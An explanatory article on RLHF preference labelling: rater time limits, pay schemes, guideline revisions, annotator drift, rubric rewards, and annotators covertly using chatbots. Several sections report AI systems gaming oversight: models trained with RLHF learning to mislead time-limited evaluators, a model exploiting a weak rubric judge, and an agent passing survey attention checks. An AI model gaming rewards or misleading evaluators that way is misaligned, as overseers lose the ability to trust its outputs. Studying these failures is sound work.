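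The guidelines told raters to look for misleading claims using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and said judging helpfulness didn't require a rigorous fact check. In one example, an answer about Michael Jackson dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines called a minor error in context. Another example was about evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, where a wrong number could matter far more.

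Google told Alba that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. It said the ratings "don't directly impact" its models' output and that it had other ways of improving accuracy. It also said its suppliers, as the employers, set pay, hours and tasks. Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this. Appen didn't respond to questions, and Accenture, another supplier, declined to discuss client work.

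Raters who ran one quick search were following these guidelines, so a reviewer applying them would have no reason to correct those raters. Splitting the work makes sense if other people check the facts and the lab keeps their ratings separate from the helpfulness ratings. If the lab combines the two, a fluent answer with a wrong dose can gain points for helpfulness from raters who had no time to notice the mistake.

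### What annotators leave unread

*Tracing How Annotators Think* gives a rough idea of how much an annotator can do in three minutes. Its 300 participants compared pairs of answers on a screen that blurred the text until they moved the mouse over it. A prompt and its two answers averaged 356 words, and participants spent about a third of a second on each word of the answers. At that speed, reading everything once takes about two minutes, which would leave one minute to check facts and decide. Just reading two 500-word answers would take five and a half minutes. The blurring slowed people down, so ordinary reading would be somewhat faster.

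Participants had no time limit, but they still skipped an average of 22 words in the answer they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. They received a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so finishing sooner raised their hourly pay. An annotator who skipped text this way in the long ibuprofen answer could miss its warning.

Skipping part of an answer can be sensible, since people often recognise the worse answer before they finish reading it. Annotators who agreed had read about the same share of the text as those who disagreed. But that doesn't show that skipping is harmless. Two annotators may agree because they both missed a warning in the text.

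People who disagreed about a pair had read it about 7% more slowly than people who agreed. The most likely explanation is that difficult pairs take longer. If so, a fixed time limit makes little difference on easy pairs but cuts people off on the pairs that need the most care. The study didn't compare different limits, so it can't confirm this.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its answer. The 35 evaluators, hired through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked,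 and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site, and another with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

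| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. The question-answering models became better at inventing or selecting evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' tests. Evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spending slightly longer on the programs written after it.

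Wen and colleagues didn't test how time pressure affects training labels, though people often cite their study in discussions of hurried annotators. The time limits applied to the people who evaluated the finished models, and the researchers never varied them. The labels for the task-specific reward model came from people with no time limit, and Chatbot Arena's visitors set their own pace. The results show that people with a few minutes can miss errors in a trained model's answers, but not that slower labelling would have produced a better model.

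In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll also question the training itself. They inspected the code and found that the reward models were never given the passage, so they couldn't determine whether an argument was true. The model in training received only the start of the passage, which in roughly 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

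The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they again withheld the passages from the reward model and cut them short for the model in training, keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Access to the full passage therefore accounted for much of the gain. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two models. The programming results may be more reliable. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short, but the critics said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that effect.

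Wen's team replied to the critique in a version of it posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document, and that cutting text short is common in RL software. On that reading, the experiment simulates annotators so hurried that they check nothing. This is a useful extreme case, but annotators with a three-minute limit can still search the passage for a quotation. Time pressure on annotators also wouldn't explain why the model in training couldn't read the whole passage.

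### Does better pay buy better judgement?

A lab could relax a deadline or pay people more to be careful within it, but higher pay doesn't necessarily improve their work. In an early experiment on Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people who earned more per task did more tasks, but didn't do them better.

Paying for accuracy has had better results. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) describes an experiment with 307 people who labelled images. Those who had clear rules and earned more for accurate labels did better work but took longer. A vendor that introduced the same bonus but kept its old time target would be making conflicting demands.

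The wording of a bonus can matter too. In *Qualitative Framing of Financial Incentives*, Madjiheurem, Sintsova and Pu (2016) described bonuses in plain English to crowdworkers labelling emotions in text. One description improved their work, but only on difficult items. It was based on the Peer Truth Serum, a scheme that pays people partly for matching others' answers. For preference labels, such a bonus could encourage annotators to guess what most people would choose, which would hide both minority views and carelessness.

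A vendor can pay a bonus for accuracy only if it can check the answers. It can usually check image labels, but it may have no way to check whether an annotator was right to prefer a short answer about ibuprofen to a full page. These experiments are therefore a better guide to paying annotators for fact-checking than for preferences.

### When speed is easier to measure than care

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how strong rewards for the parts of a job that an employer can measure well draw effort away from the parts it can't. A vendor can time every label to the second, but can only roughly judge how carefully an annotator read.

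Suppose a vendor pays $1.25 per pair. An annotator who takes five minutes earns $15 an hour, and one who spends another five minutes checking facts earns $7.50. The vendor reviews one label in 20 and fines the annotator when the reviewer disagrees. For the extra check to be worth the annotator's time, the fine must satisfy

$$\text{fine} \times \tfrac{1}{20} \times (\text{rise in agreement from taking care}) \ge \$1.25$$

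On a clear pair, a careful annotator might agree with the reviewer 90.5% of the time, compared with 50% for one who flips a coin. A fine of about $62 would be enough. On a close pair, care might raise agreement only from 50% to 52%, and the fine would have to be $1,250. A careful annotator would still disagree with the reviewer 48% of the time and lose an average of $30 per label in fines. A bonus would avoid this unfairness, but an equally effective one would cost the vendor more than $30 per label.

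For close comparisons, then, it may be better to pay by the hour and drop the speed target. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract when an employer can't measure an important part of the work. Their result depends on workers being willing to take some care without extra pay, so a vendor would need to select annotators who are. Hourly pay without a speed target also costs more per label, so a lab with a fixed budget would get fewer labels.

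### Threshold bonuses and pay that rises with quality

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compare two ways to pay annotators for careful work. Under a threshold contract, annotators earn a bonus if they pass a quality test, while under a linear contract their pay rises steadily with their score. Either contract can use the repeated-pairs test, which checks whether annotators make the same choice when they see the same pair again.

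Suppose the vendor repeats 50 pairs. It could pay $100 to anyone who is consistent on at least 45, or $2 for each consistent pair. If careful annotators match their earlier choice 95% of the time and careless ones flip a coin, average pay would be:

| Annotator | Consistent pairs out of 50 | Threshold contract | Linear contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful on every pair | 47.5 | $96 | $95 |
| Careful on 80% | 43 | $28 | $86 |
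| Careful on 50% | 36.3 | less than $1 | $73 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 50 | $100 | $100 |

The threshold gives annotators who are nearly good enough a strong reason to improve, but it gives those far below it little incentive. Going from 50% to 60% careful would add just over $1 to average pay under the threshold contract, but $4.50 under the linear one. The threshold also makes pay depend more on luck, since a fully careful annotator still misses the whole bonus about 4% of the time.

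Liu and colleagues compare each contract with an ideal in which the lab can see exactly how careful an annotator is. With $n$ checked items, the lab's shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for threshold contracts and $1/n$ for linear ones. Checking 400 items instead of 100 would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 2.3 with a threshold contract and 4 with a linear one. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no contract can improve on the linear rate.

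The advantage exists because annotators in the model dislike uncertain pay, so the lab has to compensate them for the risk of bad luck. If annotators cared only about their average earnings, they wouldn't need that compensation, and a linear contract could reach the ideal with any number of checks. Disliking uncertainty seems realistic for this workforce, since 86% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey worried about meeting their financial responsibilities.

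These results come from theory and simulations, and the researchers didn't try the contracts on paid annotators. Their model fixes the number of labels, so annotators choose how careful to be but not how fast to work. A vendor that combined the linear contract with a piece rate would still pay people to hurry. As the last row of the table shows, someone who always picks the longer answer would earn more than a careful annotator under either contract.

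### Which way would haste push the labels?

Time limits add only random error if hurried annotators choose at random, but they add shared error if those annotators use the same shortcut. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could cause shared error, because people under the same strain may shift their choices in the same direction. In their account, the reward model learns an average of the choices people make in different states. If 60% of unhurried annotators prefer the short ibuprofen answer but only 40% of hurried ones do, the reward model ranks the long answer first once more than half of the labels come from hurried annotators. Comparing annotators with each other may not reveal the problem, because the same timer affects all of them.

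Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus more on distress than on deadlines. They suggest that distress might lead annotators to reward answers that offer immediate and intense emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis and propose ways to test it, but they haven't measured the effect. They also point out that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and that there is less about people who rank answers.

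It is uncertain whether haste favours longer or shorter answers. A hurried annotator might choose the full page about ibuprofen because it looks thorough, or the three sentences because they are quicker to read. Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long, but those studies don't establish that a shorter deadline strengthens this tendency. The claim that time limits teach models to be wordy, overconfident or flattering is therefore an inference. Workers have reported lacking time to check answers, and the reading study shows that people leave text unread, but none of the research described here varied the time allowed for preference labels and measured the effect on a model.

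A lab could test the effect of time limits cheaply. It could assign the same pairs at random to annotators with three minutes, ten minutes or no limit, pay them all by the hour, and compare how often each group chose the longer or more confident answer. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would take roughly 1,600 labels in each, or more if each person labelled many pairs. That is a small fraction of what Meta collected at a typical stage of Llama 2. If the groups' choices differed, the lab could train a separate reward model and chat model on each set of labels to see whether the models differed in the same way.

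## What happens to the labels when the guidelines are revised?

Partway through a project, a lab may change its guidelines on what counts as a better answer. Unless the lab removes or redoes the earlier labels, the reward model trains on labels from both versions. Labels can also shift while the guidelines stay the same, because annotators' own standards change as they work.

### Whose view does a guideline record?

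*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines from prescriptive ones. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own opinions, so the labels work like a survey of the annotators. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply someone else's policy whether or not they agree with it. The labels then reflect the values of whoever wrote the policy, as far as annotators understand and follow it.

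To show the difference, the researchers gave 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who labelled each post as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| What the group received | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether the post met the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
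| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition made almost no difference, apparently because people fell back on their own views. A lab that only tells annotators to choose the more helpful answer may therefore be collecting their personal views without meaning to. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" could mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The high agreement under detailed guidelines shows that people can apply a policy consistently, but not that they endorse it.

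Revising a prescriptive guideline changes which labels are correct, so an annotator can follow the rules perfectly and still produce a label that the lab no longer wants a week later.

### OpenAI's reversed priorities

OpenAI revised its labelling instructions for InstructGPT throughout the project, as its researchers gave annotators feedback and worked out what they wanted to measure. It told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

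As an exception, the published evaluation instructions let annotators favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, provided it wasn't about a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. Suppose the full page about ibuprofen covers everything the user might ask but gets one detail about timing slightly wrong. A careful annotator could prefer it to the three-sentence answer under the training instructions, but should choose the short answer under the evaluation instructions, because the exception doesn't apply to medical advice.

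OpenAI therefore trained InstructGPT under one order of priorities and evaluated it under another. Annotators still preferred it to GPT-3, perhaps because the two orders rarely conflict when one answer is much better. OpenAI didn't report a comparison with a model trained under the later order, and its researchers wrote that how different instructions affect labels and models needed more study.

For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions told annotators to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help. That question is descriptive, though the document is prescriptive, so the labels on the closest pairs again depend on annotators' own tastes. OpenAI's researchers also settled unusual cases in a shared chat room, where a ruling could change the policy without any change to the written instructions.

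### Google's rule on skipping prompts

In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change to the instructions for GlobalLogic contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or maths. The new instructions told them they "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and note that the subject was outside their expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

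Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* gives the example of a niche cardiology question, which a contractor with no scientific background could previously skip. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

Google told Engadget, much as it had told Alba about Bard, that raters also judge style and format and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms. It added that the ratings, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson also said the new wording wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

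That defence depends on Google keeping the notes, and a preference label can't include one. Suppose ten raters see two answers to a cardiology question, and the correct answer is harder to read. Under the old rule, eight raters skip the question and the two specialists choose the correct answer. Under the new rule, those eight also rate the answers, and six prefer the one that reads better. The correct answer now loses six votes to four, although nobody has changed their mind or broken a rule. The published accounts don't compare Gemini ratings from before and after the change, so its actual effect is unknown.

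### Old and new labels in one pool

Suppose a lab has collected 70% of its labels under a rule that led annotators to choose the short ibuprofen answer, A, 80% of the time. It then revises the rule to favour fuller medical answers, and annotators choose A only 30% of the time in the remaining labels. A's share of the whole pool is

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.65$$

The reward model still ranks A first, as the abandoned rule did, with log-odds of 0.62. The new labels alone would give −0.85. Labels made under the new rule must make up 60% of the total just to produce a tie, so if the lab had 70,000 old labels, it would have to collect 105,000 new ones.

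Ordinary quality checks wouldn't reveal the problem, because every annotator followed the guidelines in force at the time. The lab has three main remedies:

- **Relabelling.** Annotators judge the old pairs again under the new rule. If the revision affects only medical prompts, and these make up 5% of the 70,000 pairs, the lab needs 3,500 new labels.
- **Version tags.** The vendor records which guidelines applied to each label, so the lab can give newer labels more weight. In this example, each new label would have to count 3.5 times as much as an old one to produce a tie. The lab could instead give the reward model the version as an input and always select the latest one when scoring.
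- **Discarding.** The lab drops everything collected under the old rule. The remaining labels favour A 30% of the time, as intended, but with less than a third of the data the sampling error is about 1.8 times as large.

Relabelling also shows how much the revision changed, if the lab also has some pairs judged again under the old rule. Otherwise the lab may mistake annotators' ordinary inconsistency for an effect of the new guidelines. Tagging each label with the version of the guidelines takes little effort, but the tag won't record a ruling made in a chat room. Discarding the old labels is the simplest option after a sweeping revision, but after a narrow one it wastes many labels that would have been the same under either rule.

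A lab that leaves its old labels unchanged after a revision may not notice the resulting errors from its usual accuracy figures. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. With 10% of the labels swapped at random, accuracy on the untouched test set fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers was more sensitive. For a small model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for a larger one, when about 33% were.

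The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping those on the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. A revision probably changes verdicts mostly on close pairs, where two criteria conflict, so outdated labels could do disproportionate damage. Wu's random swaps also favoured neither kind of answer, whereas labels made under an old rule all favour the same kind.

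### One annotator on two occasions

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first rated one answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. With so few comparisons, chance could account for that difference.

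This is one of the few direct measurements of drift on preference labels for chatbot answers. People matched their own earlier choices only about as often as two different people match each other's. The result also complicates the repeated-pairs test for careless annotators. If a vendor assumed that attentive people have to guess on only 10% of repeats, a 68% match rate would imply that these participants were careful just 40% of the time. They were judging answers to their own questions, so carelessness seems unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency.

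People are more consistent on some other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that annotators were highly consistent when they re-rated the similarity of the same two responses after a long delay, with the order reversed. Different annotators agreed only weakly about similarity of meaning, so these annotators seem to have held stable but different standards.

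An annotator's labels can also drift in a particular direction. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later, the reader divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. The new labels followed a similar sequence to the old ones but began one step earlier or later, so the changes weren't random. One person reading myths is thin evidence about annotators, but if a whole team's standards moved together, its members would make the same errors.

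Annotators may not notice when a recorded choice isn't theirs. Wu asked 50 people to compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. They didn't object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. Asking annotators to justify old labels is therefore a weak way to check whether they still agree with them.

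A lab can't easily avoid inconsistent labels through hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their consistency. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits instead. Calibration batches usually come at the start of a contract, so a lab would have to repeat some of them later to detect drift.

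### The order of tasks and the layout of the screen

An annotator's standard can shift within a single session. While scoring texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that they gave lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. The researchers had shuffled the texts separately for each person, which doesn't remove the order effect but stops everyone from making the same error on the same item. If a vendor sends a whole team the same pairs in the same order, the effect skews everyone's labels in the same way.

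The layout of the task can matter as much as the order of the items. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task. Everyone received the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language and labelled tweets from the same set of 3,000. Annotators who judged both categories on one screen marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech, compared with 33.5% for those who labelled their whole batch for hate speech before going through it again for offensive language.

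Models predicted offensive-language labels less accurately when annotators had produced them on a second pass through the batch. The researchers suggest fatigue as a possible reason, but they found no similar pattern for hate-speech labels.

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of language models on the labels from each version. The models disagreed about some tweets, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.75 and 0.84 for hate speech. Some of this disagreement would have occurred anyway, because different people supplied each set of labels. The models did no better on labels from their own version of the task than on labels from the others. The experiment is strong evidence that layout changes labels and weaker evidence that it gives models distinct behavior. Kern and colleagues note that if every layout is equally valid, the researcher who chooses one causes the drift.

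Examples in the guidelines can have a similar influence. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language benchmarks with questions written by crowdworkers. The workers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions, so those patterns became too common in the data. Models' scores then overstated their ability, and the models struggled with questions that didn't fit the pattern. Annotators who only choose between two answers have less opportunity to copy, but a lab that illustrates "better" with several long answers could still teach them to look for length.

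*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studied a task closer to preference labelling. Participants compared short stretches of behaviour in a simulated task, and the researchers changed only the wording of the question. One version steered people towards the reward collected along the way, and another towards how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. Wu cites this research as evidence that simple changes in wording or display shift people's preferences, but it doesn't show how large the shift would be for chatbot answers. To find out, a lab could randomly assign annotators the old or new guidelines for the same pairs of answers, then train a chat model on each set of labels, which none of these studies did.

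### Criteria that change as people see more answers

Guidelines also change because the people who write them can't foresee every kind of answer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine software practitioners who had up to 40 minutes to write criteria and grade answers from a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to accept those that were mostly proper nouns.

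The researchers call this criteria drift. People needed criteria to grade the answers, but they discovered their criteria by grading. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an answer they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A person's grades can therefore stay consistent even after they have changed their mind.

These participants set their own standards, which paid annotators usually can't do. An annotator who comes to think a rule is too strict can ask the lab to change it, keep applying it, or quietly relax it. Quietly relaxing the rule would change the labels but not the written guidelines, and annotators are more likely to do this if their vendor discourages questions.

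Early revisions can be a sign that a lab is learning what it wants. Labs should therefore grade a varied sample of answers before writing their first full guidelines, and expect to revise them again when a new model produces different kinds of answers.

### From guidelines to rubrics

During 2025 and 2026, developers increasingly trained models on rubrics. An expert, or sometimes another model, lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and weights each criterion. A language model then judges whether each new answer meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats a maths problem with a checkable solution as the simplest case, a rubric with one criterion.

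Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the score as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge thinks the criterion describes the answer and 0 if not. Faults have negative weights, so an answer earns points by avoiding them. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this:

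| Criterion | Weight | Short answer, A | Full page, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the drugs can interact | 5 | yes | yes |
| Explains the risk to blood pressure and kidneys | 3 | no | yes |
| Says which tablets carry more risk | 2 | no | yes |
| Recommends more than the maximum dose | −4 | no | no |
| Score | | 9/14 = 0.64 | 14/14 = 1 |

B wins even if 80% of people would prefer A, because the rubric's author gave no weight to brevity. B would also keep its perfect score if it contained a false statement that none of the four criteria covered. This takes prescriptive annotation further than before, because the author decides in advance what matters and by how much, and nobody's overall impression of the answer affects the score.

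Rubrics make revisions much easier. A lab can change a weight and have the judge score every stored answer again, so it doesn't have to mix scores from old and new rules. It can also see exactly which priority it changed. But the judge is another source of drift, because replacing it can change the scores even when the rubric stays the same. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried five models as judges of medical answers, the models' agreement with a panel of three stronger models ranged from 62% to 93%.

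*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes a project that trained with checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open questions. The combination worked better than either alone. Rubrics also make this kind of training possible for tasks with no single correct answer.

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions and found that it both improved and gamed the grading. With a weak judge, the model learned to earn credit it didn't deserve. By the end of the medical training, a stronger panel of judges unanimously rejected 65% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met, up from 39% at the first check. With a better judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both training judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that satisfied only half of a two-part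 criterion.

Many model judges seem somewhat lenient. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), most of the 14 models tested recognised over 96% of correct feedback on faulty programs, but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback.

A better judge didn't solve the problem of what the rubric left out. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

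| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% depended on checking facts or avoiding faults. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. An expert can list what an answer should mention much more easily than they can list all the ways it might go wrong.

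Automated tools generated the training rubrics. Experts might have written better ones, although the criteria physicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical benchmark, also give 76% of their weight to things an answer should include. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would help, and they ran each training setup only once. Their judges were all language models, and human judges might have disliked the longer answers less.

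Researchers are now testing ways to limit gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in a judge to see when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes any one of them harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts. Dropout can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, and an early repair may miss habits that the model develops later, so someone still has to read the trained model's answers and revise the rubric.

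## What changes when annotators use AI tools?

An annotator who has three minutes to compare two long answers can paste both into a chatbot and ask which is better. If the vendor forbids this and the annotator does it anyway, the lab receives a model's judgement and believes it came from a person. Some vendors and labs instead build AI into the task, for example by showing annotators a suggested choice or a list of possible mistakes. A lab can also train on AI feedback instead of using annotators.

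The same model could produce the same label in all three cases, but the lab would know different things about how the label was made. With AI feedback, the lab knows where each label came from and can rewrite the judge's instructions. With built-in assistance, it knows what the annotator saw but not how much that affected their choice. When annotators use a model despite a ban, the lab doesn't know that a model was involved, or which one, so it can't correct for that model's tendencies.

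### How many crowdworkers use AI to write?

The best-known estimate of AI use by crowd workers comes from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. Around the start of June 2023, they paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the 46 distinct summaries involved a language model.

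General-purpose detectors worked poorly on this task. GPTZero, for example, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. The team therefore trained its own classifier on human text from a study that predated ChatGPT and on 320 ChatGPT summaries of the same abstracts. In tests, this classifier sorted 99% of summaries correctly. The estimate depends on the probability threshold for flagging a summary. The classifier flagged 21 of the 46 summaries at a threshold of 50% and 15 at 98%. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the lower threshold and 20% to 45% for the higher one.

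The researchers also logged keystrokes and pasting. Five people typed their whole summary, and the classifier correctly labelled all five summaries as human. That is a weak check, since a classifier that wrongly flagged 30% of human work would still get all five right about one time in six. The pasted summaries provide better evidence. Thirteen of them shared little text with the original abstract, so the pasted words had probably come from elsewhere, and the classifier flagged ten of those thirteen even at the stricter threshold. But the classifier had learned to recognise only ChatGPT's output, so it could have missed people who used another chatbot or reworded what they pasted.

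A month later the team repeated the task with 168 people on Prolific and again estimated that about a third had used AI. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues then randomly assigned 720 people to nine versions of the task (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Some versions asked people not to use AI, and some made it harder by disabling copy and paste or showing the abstract as an image.

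| Version of the task | AI use, by classifier | AI use, by admission |
|---|---|---|
| No request and no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Direct request, abstract shown as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request, copy and paste disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

The request alone reduced admissions far more than it reduced the classifier's estimate of AI use, which suggests that some people kept using AI but stopped admitting it. These differences are uncertain, though, because each version had only about 80 people. Outright denial was common even among people whose work bore near-certain signs of AI use, such as text from ChatGPT's own interface. Only 11 of these 31 people admitted using it.

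More recent figures are self-reported. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero found that 34% of participants on an online research platform reported using language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. If people under-report as much as they did on Prolific, the true share is higher. For 2026 there are reports of dismissals and accounts from workers, but they aren't enough to calculate a rate.

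None of these figures measures how often annotators use AI tools for preference labels. A chatbot can produce in seconds a summary that takes an annotator several minutes to write, but pasting a prompt and two short answers into a chatbot might take longer than reading them and choosing one. Annotators have more reason to use a chatbot when the answers are long, when they don't know the subject, or when they must give a written reason for their choice. Use could therefore be rare on easy pairs and common on the specialist pairs for which labs pay most.

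### Reports from AI-training platforms

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reported that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in their training work. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) added that, according to internal documents, agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors were auditing them for AI-assisted shortcuts. The dismissals show that some annotators use AI tools and that vendors sometimes catch them, but the number caught depends on how closely vendors check.

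The problem predates these reports. Futurism, drawing on internal Scale AI documents that Inc. obtained, described a programme to train Google's models that was meant to employ subject experts. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted large amounts of what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of them were still paid.

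Two workers described their use of AI in an article that a forum user, Infrapink, reposted. Alice felt no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks and said only "the sloppiest of users" get caught, because a chatbot will avoid its usual telltale habits if told to. Bob said he had secretly used AI at Outlier before the platform promoted him to a job that included catching others who did the same. He recalled managers wavering between mild tolerance and an outright ban. These are two pseudonymous accounts, but a rule that changes from month to month would itself make labels inconsistent, since some would come from people working alone and others from people who thought AI was acceptable.

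A ban on AI tools can also be hard to obey. Search engines now often put an AI-written summary above their results, so an annotator who follows the guidelines and looks up a drug interaction may read that summary before reaching a medical source.

### How vendors look for AI use

Vendors can run AI-text detectors only on what annotators write, such as the reasons they give for their choices, because a preference label is just a click. Even on written work, false alarms are a serious risk. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors attributed 61% of the essays to AI. Detectors have changed since, but a vendor that suspended people on such evidence would lose careful annotators who write plain, formulaic English, along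 with their preferences.

Gold questions don't help much either, because a good chatbot passes them. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that answered surveys and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. A chatbot would probably also give the same answer if a vendor showed it the same pair twice, so an annotator who copied its answers would look consistent.

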